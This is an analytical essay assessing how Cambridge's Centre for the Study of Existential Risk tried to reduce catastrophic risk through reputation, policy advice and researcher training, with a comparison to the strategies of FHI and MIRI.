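# How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk planned to reduce catastrophic risk

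## What was CSER's plan, and why did it start with Cambridge's reputation?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and looks for ways to make them less likely. Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. Price then held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. Rees, a cosmologist, was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, and Tallinn was a software engineer who had co-founded Skype. CSER is now one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the other two work on artificial intelligence (AI). The political scientist S. M. Amadae has directed CSER since March 2025, according to the Institute's staff page, *Sonja Amadae*.

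CSER's leaders have used the term "existential risk" broadly. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of CSER's funders, interviewed several of them in about 2017. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director, defined an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically shrink its prospects. Price included anything that would send the survivors back "to the dark ages". A global catastrophic risk is a threat of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. Price saw little use in sharply separating the two kinds of risk, since they raise much the same questions. But he wanted somebody to keep the most extreme outcomes in mind, and borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a disease that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 98 per cent, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

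The idea for the centre goes back to a taxi ride that Price and Tallinn shared in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that he had never met anyone who found the matter so pressing, let alone someone so well grounded in the software business. Price was about to move to Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, who had long warned about biotechnology, and he thought he might act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn. Tallinn came to give a public lecture, probably the one that CSaP's *The intelligence stairway* (2012) advertised for 1 February 2012. According to Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, the three agreed during that visit to set up a centre.

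### From reputation to lower risk

A theory of change explains how an organisation expects its activities to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. The following outline of CSER's theory is a rough reconstruction from several statements that its founders and staff made over about ten years.

1. Reputation makes a risk respectable. The founders wanted to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of the university's scientific reputation, towards humanity's long-term survival, in words that CSER still has on its website.
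2. Experts then meet and assess the risk. Rees has made this case most often.
3. Policymakers and companies listen. Price told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that links to government and to the technology industry had been part of the model from the beginning.
4. Trained researchers continue the work. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* lists field-building, the creation of a lasting community of researchers and practitioners, as one of three main goals.
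5. The risk falls. Price's 2013 wording was modest: the founders hoped to "shift some probability from the bad side to the good".

CSER started with Cambridge's reputation partly because its founders had little else to start with. In April 2015 Hebden wrote that CSER "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place". Its first postdoctoral researchers started that September. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had joined in November 2012 to build the centre up, told her that people wrongly assumed a university would give money to any centre with famous names attached. So for about three years CSER consisted mostly of its founders, its advisers, a small staff, meetings and grant applications.

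### The reputation trap

In a planning conversation in spring 2012, Price told Rees that some of the subjects they had in mind had a poor reputation, calling them "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered, since serious dangers might be neglected because of how they sounded. Price recounted this ten years later in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022), but it fits his 2013 essay, where he already worried that catastrophic risk had an image problem.

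Price calls the underlying difficulty the reputation trap. A subject is in the trap when anyone who takes it seriously loses standing. Other scientists avoid the subject for fear of losing theirs, and they do not consider the evidence of those who work on it, however good it is. As a result, no respected scientist re-examines the subject, and its low reputation survives whether or not it was deserved.

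He does not want to abolish such traps, because they spare science a great deal of wasted effort, and when they go wrong the harm is usually delay. The Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren faced ridicule before they won a Nobel prize for showing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and patients presumably waited longer for good treatment. Price asks how much harm the same delay would do if the ridiculed researcher had found a new way for a pandemic to start.

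CSER planned to act as what Price calls a reputational counterweight, lending Cambridge's name and the names of its supporters to neglected topics to make them more respectable. The advisory board was the most visible part of this plan. By 2014 it included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to the University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014). Price told Hebden that the founders had deliberately picked extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Some of the advisers were leading figures in AI, synthetic biology or economics, but Hawking was famous for theoretical physics. His presence showed outsiders that a clever person took the subject seriously, but not that the danger was real.

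Price also expected the counterweight to help show which neglected risks deserved attention and which could safely stay at the margins. Rees's idea of convening power was that a prestigious institution could get leading experts into one room. He told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that Cambridge could gather some of the world's best scientists and work out which scenarios policymakers could dismiss as science fiction and which were real enough to plan for. He estimated that at most a few dozen people were thinking about extreme risks. He said their work would be more than worthwhile if it cut the probability of such a disaster by even "one part in a thousand".

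A seminar early in 2015 gives some idea of how the sorting worked. Researchers had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and CSER invited two scientists who disagreed about whether such work should continue. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had multiplied the small chance of an escape by the size of the pandemic that might follow, and calculated that a year of this research in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. He told Hebden that the work would be too dangerous even if his estimate was accurate only to within a factor of 1,000. Derek Smith of Cambridge, a co-author of one of the original studies, replied that without the research nobody could tell whether to spend millions preparing for a natural version of the same virus. Cambridge's reputation had brought the right people together, but they still disagreed,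 and a policymaker in the audience would have had to choose between them.

### Small chances and large losses

The case for examining disreputable claims rests on comparing the harm from two kinds of error. A false positive means spending time on a danger that doesn't exist, and a false negative means dismissing one that does. Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that people rightly tolerate an error less when its consequences are worse. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

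Suppose an inquiry costs *c* and would avert a loss *L* if the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that it is real, the expected benefit is *p* × *L*, so the inquiry is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *c*/*L*. To illustrate, if *c* is £1 million and *L* is £1 trillion, the inquiry is worthwhile when the chance of a real danger is greater than one in a million. This assumes that finding the danger is enough to stop it. If the inquiry had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of averting the loss, the threshold would rise to one in ten thousand, still far below the level at which most people would call a claim plausible.

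A single researcher facing the same choice, again with invented figures, would lose £500,000 in posts and grants by taking up the topic. Her own share of a trillion-pound loss, spread evenly over eight billion people, is £125, so on self-interest alone she should decline even if she is certain that the danger is real. She may be public-spirited, or hope for fame if events prove her right, but at odds of one in a million that hope is not worth much. An institution can reduce her private cost without changing the public benefit. It pays her salary, and respected colleagues share the embarrassment with her. Her next employer is also less likely to see the topic as a personal eccentricity if she has studied it at Cambridge.

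CSER also made this problem a subject of research. In 2015 it won funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project with five parts, one of which dealt with extreme risk and the culture of science. In 2017 it held a workshop at Trinity College, Cambridge, with philosophers of science and some speakers whom the organisers called their mavericks. It asked whether scientists could build a "Maverick Room" in which useful outsiders would be safe.

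Prestige is a doubtful solution, however, because it can protect bad ideas as easily as good ones. Price's own story contains an example. In 2011 a team of physicists reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, and a physicist friend of his found this less incredible than another surprising claim of that year because respectable scientists had done the work. The result was wrong because someone on the team had failed to tighten an optical cable. When prestige is used as a counterweight, people still choose what to examine by reputation, and a well-connected group with a poor argument could use it just as well.

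The low bar creates a problem because anybody can claim that something could cause a trillion-pound loss. A thousand such claims would justify a thousand inquiries at £1 million each, and the formula does not rank them for a funder who cannot afford them all. Nor can anyone reliably tell whether a claimed risk has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, although the decision depends on the difference. Price acknowledged the problem in 2015, when he asked whether science could avoid harmful traps without "opening the floodgates" and answered that he was not sure.

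### Price's test case: cold fusion

The other surprising claim of 2011 concerned cold fusion, which Price later used as his worked example of a reputation trap. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons reported that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They inferred that a nuclear reaction was taking place at room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and the field became a well-known example of bad science. Price argued that even a small chance that cold fusion was real justified investigating it, because a cheap, clean source of energy would be so valuable and checking would cost so little. He set the minimum chance at 5 per cent, which he thought generous to his critics.

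He also followed particular claimants, including Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who said that his reactor produced commercially useful heat. In late 2015 Price thought the signs were good and suspected that the field would soon be mainstream. When Rossi's one-year trial then ended, the expert appointed to judge it reported that the reactor had produced many times as much energy as it used. The company backing Rossi was not convinced and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, and they settled out of court in 2017. Price later conceded that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with the company.

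The other claimant was Robert Godes, whose firm Brillouin Energy had favourable reports from a tester at the laboratory SRI International. Several critics had bet against Price, at long odds, that within three years neither man would produce enough evidence to make it more likely than not that his device worked. In March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not done so, but wrote that Brillouin very probably had. A few months later the three judges, all physicists, ruled against Price on both devices. That year, a team of university researchers funded by Google reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of cold fusion.

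Price replies that none of this affects his main point. The bets were about a 50 per cent bar, and his argument needs only a much lower one, which the judges were more willing to grant. The Google team had thought the question worth asking for the reason he had given, that the world badly needed new sources of energy. He also argues that critics who ignored the cost of a false negative were at fault even if cold fusion never works, much as a reckless driver is at fault even when nobody is hurt.

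This seems right as a defence of looking, but it is less reassuring about the sorting that was supposed to follow. Price had set out to correct for other people's prejudice, and on Brillouin's device he ended up more confident than the judges thought the evidence allowed. The idea of the trap may have made this harder to notice. In 2015 he told readers that if they thought him flakey without having studied the evidence, their reaction was a symptom of the trap. When a physicist on a committee vetoed his essay for an anthology, he took the veto as another instance. He may have been right, but a weak essay would have been vetoed too. In 2022 he still gave at least 80 per cent credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that said its devices produced large amounts of heat by non-chemical means.

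The episode does support the first step of CSER's plan, though awkwardly. A prestigious name made a taboo subject safer to work on, as CSER's founders supposed it could, even though Google reported that it had found nothing. After the Google paper, the European Union gave two cold fusion projects nearly €10 million between them, and the official description of one cited Google's work. A US Navy laboratory organised its own study. Its chief scientist said that earlier researchers had considered the topic "a career ender", and that the impetus for the study came from seeing the paper in *Nature*.

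### Did the counterweight work for AI?

In 2015 Price believed that the method was already succeeding with AI. He told Hebden that the topic had become much more mainstream in two years, and "that's partly thanks to CSER". But Price was a founder of CSER, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the article, was hardly neutral either. It had run a conference on AI safety with CSER in Puerto Rico that January, and the institute's *University of Cambridge* describes a later grant that paid for a CSER director.

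Many other things were also drawing attention to the risks of AI. Hebden herself mentioned that the founders of the AI company DeepMind and members of IBM's Watson team had begun to voice concern. Hawking and Musk had audiences independent of CSER, so a headline about either of them is poor evidence of its influence. Other groups were already working on the subject. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-maker, list Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute alongside CSER. A later book chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, attributes the movement's rise to its close ties to major donors, the AI boom of the 2010s and its supporters' engagement in leading AI laboratories, with generative AI then bringing the subject to the public in the 2020s. "Partly" is a careful word, and CSER probably did contribute something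 through meetings and well-known names, but how much is unknown. Little of that contribution can have come from research by CSER's own postdocs, since none had started yet.

AI risk had not become fully respectable either. In 2023, when the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was doing harm in the present. They called talk of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that it served technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price (2023) replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Someone who wants to dismiss the risk must therefore be very sure, and Price did not believe that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be so confident when leading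 AI scientists such as Stuart Russell disagreed with them. He used commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

Price's argument works well against the dismissal but less well against the complaint about priorities. Checking a cold fusion device takes some money and risks a little embarrassment, whereas a mistaken alarm about AI could use up political attention and lead to bad laws, so a false positive does more harm. He answered that governments should deal with present and future harms together, because decisions made now limit the choices available later. That is sensible advice, but a low bar for taking a risk seriously doesn't determine how much time or money each kind of harm should get. The counterweight also didn't end the dismissal. Governments were paying attention to the subject by 2023, but the editors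 of a leading scientific journal still dismissed it in much the tone that Price and Rees had worried about in 2012.

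## What did CSER's policy advice and researcher training achieve?

CSER had sought governments' attention since its early years. Price thought of the community it was building as having horizontal links between academic disciplines and vertical links between researchers and decision-makers in government and industry. In an update on its first year with a research team, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2016) listed joint work with Cambridge groups in synthetic biology, food security, machine learning, conservation and international law. The vertical links were newer, and CSER was still making contact with UK government departments and opening discussions with the United Nations.

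CSER did much of its policy work in private. Its workshops that autumn were by invitation only, and one was for a government department it did not name. To advise on the treaty that bans biological weapons, researchers gathered interested parties and gave each five minutes to speak, under the rule that nobody may reveal who said what. They then wrote up the results in several versions for different readers. CSER's staff also met senior civil servants through the policy fellowships of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, and sent written evidence to parliamentary committees and international bodies.

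When CSER had too little data to forecast a risk, it used structured expert elicitation, a way of consulting experts that tries to control for their biases. In the version it used for horizon scanning, experts investigate a question, discuss it and make estimates, which the organisers combine into one answer. This makes expert judgement more orderly and easier to check, but the answer still depends on whom the organisers invite.

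The boldest claims about what this work achieved are in *Existential Risk*, a 2021 impact case study by the University of Cambridge. Cambridge submitted it to the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades university research and influences how much public money each university receives. Cambridge wanted a high score, so it had good reason to describe CSER's role as generously as the evidence allowed. CSER staff were more cautious when writing for colleagues. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes warned that officials sometimes never use the advice they get, and that it can be difficult to track an effect or claim credit for it.

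### The parliamentary group and Lord Bird's bill

In a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, Natalie Jones, a Cambridge PhD student affiliated with CSER, and her co-authors proposed an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) for future generations. APPGs are groups of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a subject. Parliament recognises them but gives them no powers or money, so charities or companies pay for many of the active ones. Jones and her co-authors saw better policy for future generations as a way to reduce existential risk, and the group as a first step towards support from all parties.

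The group already existed when the journal published the paper. According to the APPG for Future Generations' report on 2019–20, Cambridge students had set it up in October 2017, with CSER's support, on the recommendation of an early version of the paper. CSER's account of its role grew over time. In 2019 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk credited students "mentored by CSER researchers". By early 2020 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020) said that "CSER founded" the group, and a year later Cambridge told the assessors that CSER researchers had created it. Some of the founders may have been both students and CSER affiliates, as Jones was, but the assessors saw only the account that gave CSER the most credit.

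Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when it had 23 members and few parliamentarians came to its events. It grew after grants paid for two part-time coordinators, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, and had 108 members by June 2021. The first 15 months of their work cost about £38,000, paid by charitable funders. CSER contributed some staff time, and Rees was the sponsoring peer.

Lord Bird, who founded the *Big Issue* magazine, became co-chair in February 2019 and visited CSER a few weeks later to discuss a bill. The bill would have made public bodies assess how their decisions affect future generations, and created a UK-wide commissioner (in later drafts, a commission) to look after those generations' interests. The government said in March 2020 that it could not support the bill as it stood. According to Brian and Hilton's *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (2021),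 the coordinators then helped redraft it to appeal more to Conservatives. The House of Lords passed the new version in February 2022 and sent it to the Commons (UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022)), but it went no further. Bird introduced it again that July, and it lapsed at the end of the session. Most bills that the government does not sponsor fail to become law.

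Bird gave Cambridge a testimonial for the case study, confirming that without CSER's work his campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist. At the bill's third reading in the Lords, however, Bird (2022), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate*, said the bill had begun "very much as an imitation" of a Welsh law. Both statements can be true, since the Welsh law may have been the model while CSER's people gave advice and encouragement. But the coordinators, who worked on the campaign more closely than anyone at CSER, wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how far the bill would have got without them.

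The group was fragile. Hilton reviewed its record in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, written under the forum name weeatquince (2025). By 2024 the group had one member of staff, and when a family emergency took her to the United States, nobody could replace her. It lost its registration that March and held no more events until November 2025. Its largest project, an inquiry into long-term policymaking that included questioning former heads of the Civil Service, remained unpublished.

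### The House of Lords inquiry

The group had more success with a smaller request. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Rees and 16 other members of the group asked the House of Lords for a committee on how the UK prepares for future risks. The Lords agreed, and it was one of only three such committees they set up in 2020. The coordinators believed that nobody else was asking for it. The pandemic made the request easier to grant, but the committee is still better evidence of the group's influence than the bill, because the group asked for something specific and got it.

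Rees sat on the committee at the time, as did Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who had arranged in 2019 to spend about a day a week at CSER as a visitor. In CSER's submission to the committee, *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues advised it to stop treating each hazard separately and to ask three things about any possible catastrophe: which vital system would fail, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent or contain it. A new disease, for example, becomes a global catastrophe if it kills a large share of those who catch it, travels through transport networks, and gets past the authorities unnoticed. They also wanted regular horizon scanning across all areas of risk, and more investment in systems on which many kinds of resilience depend, such as power and food.

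*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, has much in common with CSER's policy advice. The committee found that the government's risk assessment could not cope with linked or cascading risks and was biased against unlikely but very damaging ones. It preferred general resilience to forecasting one danger at a time, and proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a new Government Chief Risk Officer.

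That overlap does not prove much, because the committee had received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, and many people were learning the same lesson from the pandemic. Some of the report's main themes, such as excessive official secrecy and the use of volunteers, owe little or nothing to CSER's evidence. CSER's influence probably came more through Rees than through anything its researchers submitted. When the Lords debated the report, the minister described it as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

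The government accepted many of the recommendations, rejected two, and put off a decision on the new office. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers added that they had already identified many of the improvements through their own reviews and other reports. The dates partly support this, since officials had promised to review their methods of risk assessment in November 2020, a year before the committee reported. Brian and Hilton credited that promise largely to a paper that Hilton and Baylon had written as CSER research affiliates. So people linked to CSER may have influenced even the part of the reform that predated the committee's report, although the evidence for this comes from the people claiming the credit.

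Hilton's retrospective describes the changes up to December 2025 as "incremental, although not transformative". The public register of risks had become more detailed, and officials were looking at some risks over five years instead of two. The government had appointed a head of resilience, but without statutory powers. It had not publicly changed the spending rules, and the register still left out very unlikely disasters such as a supervolcanic eruption.

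Hilton also estimated the group's contribution in two ways. The first, attribution, is the group's share of all the outside work that led to a change, so the shares of every organisation involved add up to 100 per cent. In 2021 Brian and Hilton had put it at 85 per cent for the risk review. By 2025 Hilton put it at 50 per cent for the review and the committee together, because other organisations had done much of the work of getting recommendations adopted. The second, counterfactual impact, is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group, which Hilton put at 67 per cent. Different organisations' counterfactual impacts can add up to far more than 100 per cent. If ten organisations each take a necessary step that no other could take, each has a counterfactual impact of 100 per cent.

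Both figures are guesses by someone who did the work, but the distinction helps to interpret the case study. One of the group's coordinators told Cambridge that the group would not exist without CSER's research. That may well be true, but CSER's share of what the group later achieved could still be small.

The problems the committee had identified persisted. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Rees (2023) complained that "we are still in denial" about newly emerging threats. In January 2026 the Lords appointed another committee, on national resilience. Its inquiry covers the links between different risks, among other subjects (Hazards Forum, 2026).

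### Did CSER change what OpenAI published?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2018, after a workshop CSER organised with the Future of Humanity Institute. It surveyed how people might use AI to cause harm, from cyberattacks to propaganda. It encouraged AI researchers to take more care over what they published, and suggested that some work might need a risk assessment first. In early 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse. Cambridge told the assessors that the company had acted "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", and that its decision had changed behaviour across the field.

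OpenAI's decision came after the report's recommendation and was consistent with it. To show that the report caused the decision, Cambridge would have needed evidence of what OpenAI would have done without it. A document from the time in which OpenAI gave the report as a reason would have helped, as would an account from the people who made the decision. Instead, the university relied on a testimonial from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes AI companies. CSER's staff later worked with the Partnership on publication norms, so the programme lead could speak about the debate that followed but was poorly placed to explain OpenAI's reasons.

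OpenAI employees were also among the report's co-authors, so the company may have been following advice that came partly from its own staff, and might have reached the same view without Cambridge. More plausibly, CSER helped to organise the discussion in which the new norm developed. The report did have readers in government, since a House of Lords committee on AI and a group led by two US government departments each cited it in a footnote.

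### Who vouched for the case study?

Six of the 12 items of supporting evidence in the case study are testimonials, and most of the witnesses had worked with CSER. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was on CSER's advisory board. Browne, who wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had been a visitor at CSER. Bird and the coordinator came from the parliamentary group that CSER said it had created. Their testimonials may still be true, and people who worked with CSER were well placed to know what it did. But Cambridge chose the witnesses, and they were unlikely to play down a partner's role in a document meant to win it funding.

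Cambridge's most surprising claim in the case study is that a report from a Vatican workshop partly informed *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's letter on the environment. Partha Dasgupta, the Cambridge economist who chaired CSER's management board, helped to organise the workshop, which was on sustainability, in May 2014. Afterwards he spoke to the Pope and encouraged him to talk about climate change. The report came out in April 2015, a month before the letter. The supporting evidence is the letter itself, which cannot show what persuaded the Pope to write it.

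Dasgupta's conversation may have mattered, but CSER's part in it is hard to see. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived 16 months after the Vatican workshop, and Dasgupta had been at Cambridge since 1992. The university entered the case study under philosophy and stated that all the impact in it was "made possible thanks to the research conducted by CSER philosophers", which is hard to believe for the workshop, at least.

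### Training researchers

The field-building figures are easier to check, though they mostly measure activity. CSER grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. By the time of the case study, it had held two international conferences and more than 35 expert workshops, and had hosted over 60 visitors. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted CSER to train future leaders of the field, but it was short of administrators because most of its grants did not pay for them, and its funding was due to run out in September 2018. In 2020 CSER was still recruiting researchers on a grant, which lasted until August 2024, so new researchers had no guarantee that they could stay in the field.

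CSER's most durable early product was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI. It began as a CSER side project and opened in October 2016, with plans for five postdoctoral researchers in Cambridge and more posts at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. CSER's role in the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI safety is less clear. The meeting led to a research agenda that thousands of researchers endorsed, but CSER's own 2019 report calls the meeting a Future of Life Institute conference.

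Cambridge also claimed that CSER had influenced organisations elsewhere. The Global Challenges Foundation commissioned two reports from it in 2019, on the governance and the causes of global catastrophic risk. CSER researchers also contributed to a joint project on biological risks by a Cambridge college and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Browne said the project had increased both partners' influence on policy. This work is useful, but a commission shows only that a client valued CSER's research, not that the client changed course because of it.

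The later careers of the people CSER trained are harder to trace. Its reports from 2016, 2019 and 2020 contain long introductions to new staff but little information about where anyone went next. One exception is Amritha Jayanti, a summer visitor who wrote about autonomous weapons with a CSER researcher and then got a position at Harvard's Belfer Center. A list of former staff and their later jobs would have been useful to CSER, which hoped to supply a whole field with researchers.

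The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a one-year master's degree that took its first students in October 2025, should make this easier to follow. *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026) reports that there were about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, medicine and politics. They graduated in July 2026 and were moving into finance, the civil service and think tanks, among other fields. CSER plans to admit its first PhD students in autumn 2027. A degree course brings in new people every year, which short research contracts cannot guarantee, but it is too early to tell whether these graduates will reduce any risk in their new jobs.

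### A small community with large influence?

The same few people appear repeatedly in these cases. Rees co-founded CSER, sponsored the parliamentary group, helped to secure the Lords committee and then sat on it while CSER gave it evidence. Hilton and Baylon ran the parliamentary group and were also CSER affiliates. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern about a community that grew out of AI safety, the study of existential risk, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together. The paper argues that this small, close-knit group has gained a large influence over policy while developing its ideas mostly among people who already share them.

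CSER's supporters would accept part of this description and call it a success. Three years before Ahmed and colleagues published, someone at CSER commented on Brian and Hilton's report and praised the "very successful and effective policy engagement network" that had grown up in Britain. The commenter thought the network had probably done much to interest the government in catastrophic risks. Both sides agree that it had influence, but they disagree about whether enough outsiders could challenge it.

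On that point CSER has a better defence than much of the AI safety movement. It works inside a university, alongside lawyers, ecologists and engineers, and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. Its researchers have also criticised their own field. One paper in its 2020 report found that people concerned with existential risk often repeated probability estimates based on badly applied methods, even when better ones existed. The Lords committee also took evidence in public from many people with no connection to CSER, and ministers were free to reject its advice and did so twice.

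British risk policy is also a poor example of large influence, since the bill failed and the reforms to risk assessment were modest. Ahmed and colleagues' criticism is stronger where there was less outside scrutiny. For example, the Malicious Use report helped to shape a debate about what AI companies should publish, but some of its authors worked for one of those companies, and a partner organisation later vouched for its effect.

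## How did CSER's strategy differ from those of FHI and MIRI?

Two older organisations shared CSER's broad aim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent non-profit in Berkeley, California, dates from 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005. CSER's plan started with reputation, while FHI started with ideas and hoped they would gain acceptance. MIRI spent most of its history looking for a technical solution to the dangers of AI, but decided in 2023 that nobody was likely to find one in time.

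### FHI: a protected space for big questions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with enough money from the entrepreneur James Martin to pay a few people for three years. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he recalled wanting "a little space" for work on big questions and looking for clever people who could work without an established method. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's earliest researchers, described how the institute worked and warned that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete.

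FHI's researchers looked for an important question that universities were neglecting, showed that progress was possible, drew other people in, and then moved on to another. They did this with AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, and hired technical AI safety researchers that year and the next. In 2017 it started a programme on AI governance, which grew into its largest team and left the university in 2021.

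Some of FHI's work was about how to reason with very small probabilities. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the calculation may be more likely to contain a mistake than the disaster is to happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth, and that one such calculation in a thousand is badly wrong. If *q* is the chance of disaster when the calculation is wrong, the total risk is roughly one in a billion plus *q*/1,000. Unless *q* is below one in a million, the second term is larger, so most of the risk may come from the possible mistake. Another FHI team used fossil evidence to set an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction, and argued that the dangers people create are greater. Results like these reduce risk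 only indirectly, by helping other people decide what to work on.

CSER built on this research. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh called FHI's work foundational, but they wanted the field to cover more kinds of danger and learn from established specialists in disasters and risk. FHI relied on a small group of generalists to come up with new ideas, whereas CSER hoped to interest people who already had careers in other subjects.

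FHI's researchers had a lot of freedom but little job security. The institute gave them two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent. Sandberg defended this as the only way to take a chance on unusual people, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone.

### MIRI: from mathematics to a public alarm

MIRI changed its plan more often than FHI did. In a *Mission and Strategy Update* that January, MIRI (2024) gave these dates:

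- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.
- **About 2003:** Yudkowsky had concluded that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue goals that are good for people.
- **About 2006 to 2012:** It mainly built communities interested in existential risk and in clear thinking.
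- **2013:** It began to concentrate on mathematical research that it called Agent Foundations.
- **2017 to 2020:** It moved to research that needed more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this had "largely failed".
- **2021 to 2022:** It looked for a better plan and published its increasingly gloomy views.
- **2023:** It put policy and public communication ahead of research.

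According to an old profile on a donation website, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mathematics was meant to provide "formal tools" for designing and analysing AI systems, so that they would be safer once built. Under this plan, MIRI had to convince the few people who might do or use the research, and had little need of ministers or famous advisers.

MIRI's leaders gave up on the plan partly because alignment research, their own and other people's, was going far too slowly. They had also become more hopeful about politics. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected, and many people had read an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. They still thought their policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan they knew of looked worse.

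In May 2024, Duleba wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the new aim was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems". In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's governance staff drafted a treaty to go with the book, and later proposed a fuller agreement. Under the version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, governments would halt dangerous advances but people could keep using today's safe applications.

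Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that technical arguments addressed to government scientists, regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. The approach she preferred was much closer to CSER's.

### Whom did each organisation have to persuade?

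| | CSER | FHI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audience** | Scientists, officials and companies | Academics first, then officials and AI engineers | Technical researchers; since 2023, governments and the public |
| **Main output** | Meetings, policy advice, papers | Concepts, books, new research topics | Mathematics and technical papers; since 2023, a book and a draft treaty |
| **Risks** | Many, including AI, biotechnology and climate | Many, with more on AI from about 2011 | AI |
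| **Staff** | Specialists from many disciplines | Generalists, often on short contracts | People who share its broad view of AI |
| **Funders** | Mostly foundations | Martin and his Oxford school, an insurer, then Open Philanthropy | Individual donors, some of them very rich |
| **How it could fail** | Experts meet but nobody acts | Good ideas lose their home or find no users | Governments refuse to stop, or its forecasts look wrong |

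MIRI's present strategy is the most demanding of the three. CSER can count a better risk register as progress, but MIRI wants rival governments to agree to halt AI development and to enforce that agreement. Its fallback is to persuade governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt development later if they decide they must.

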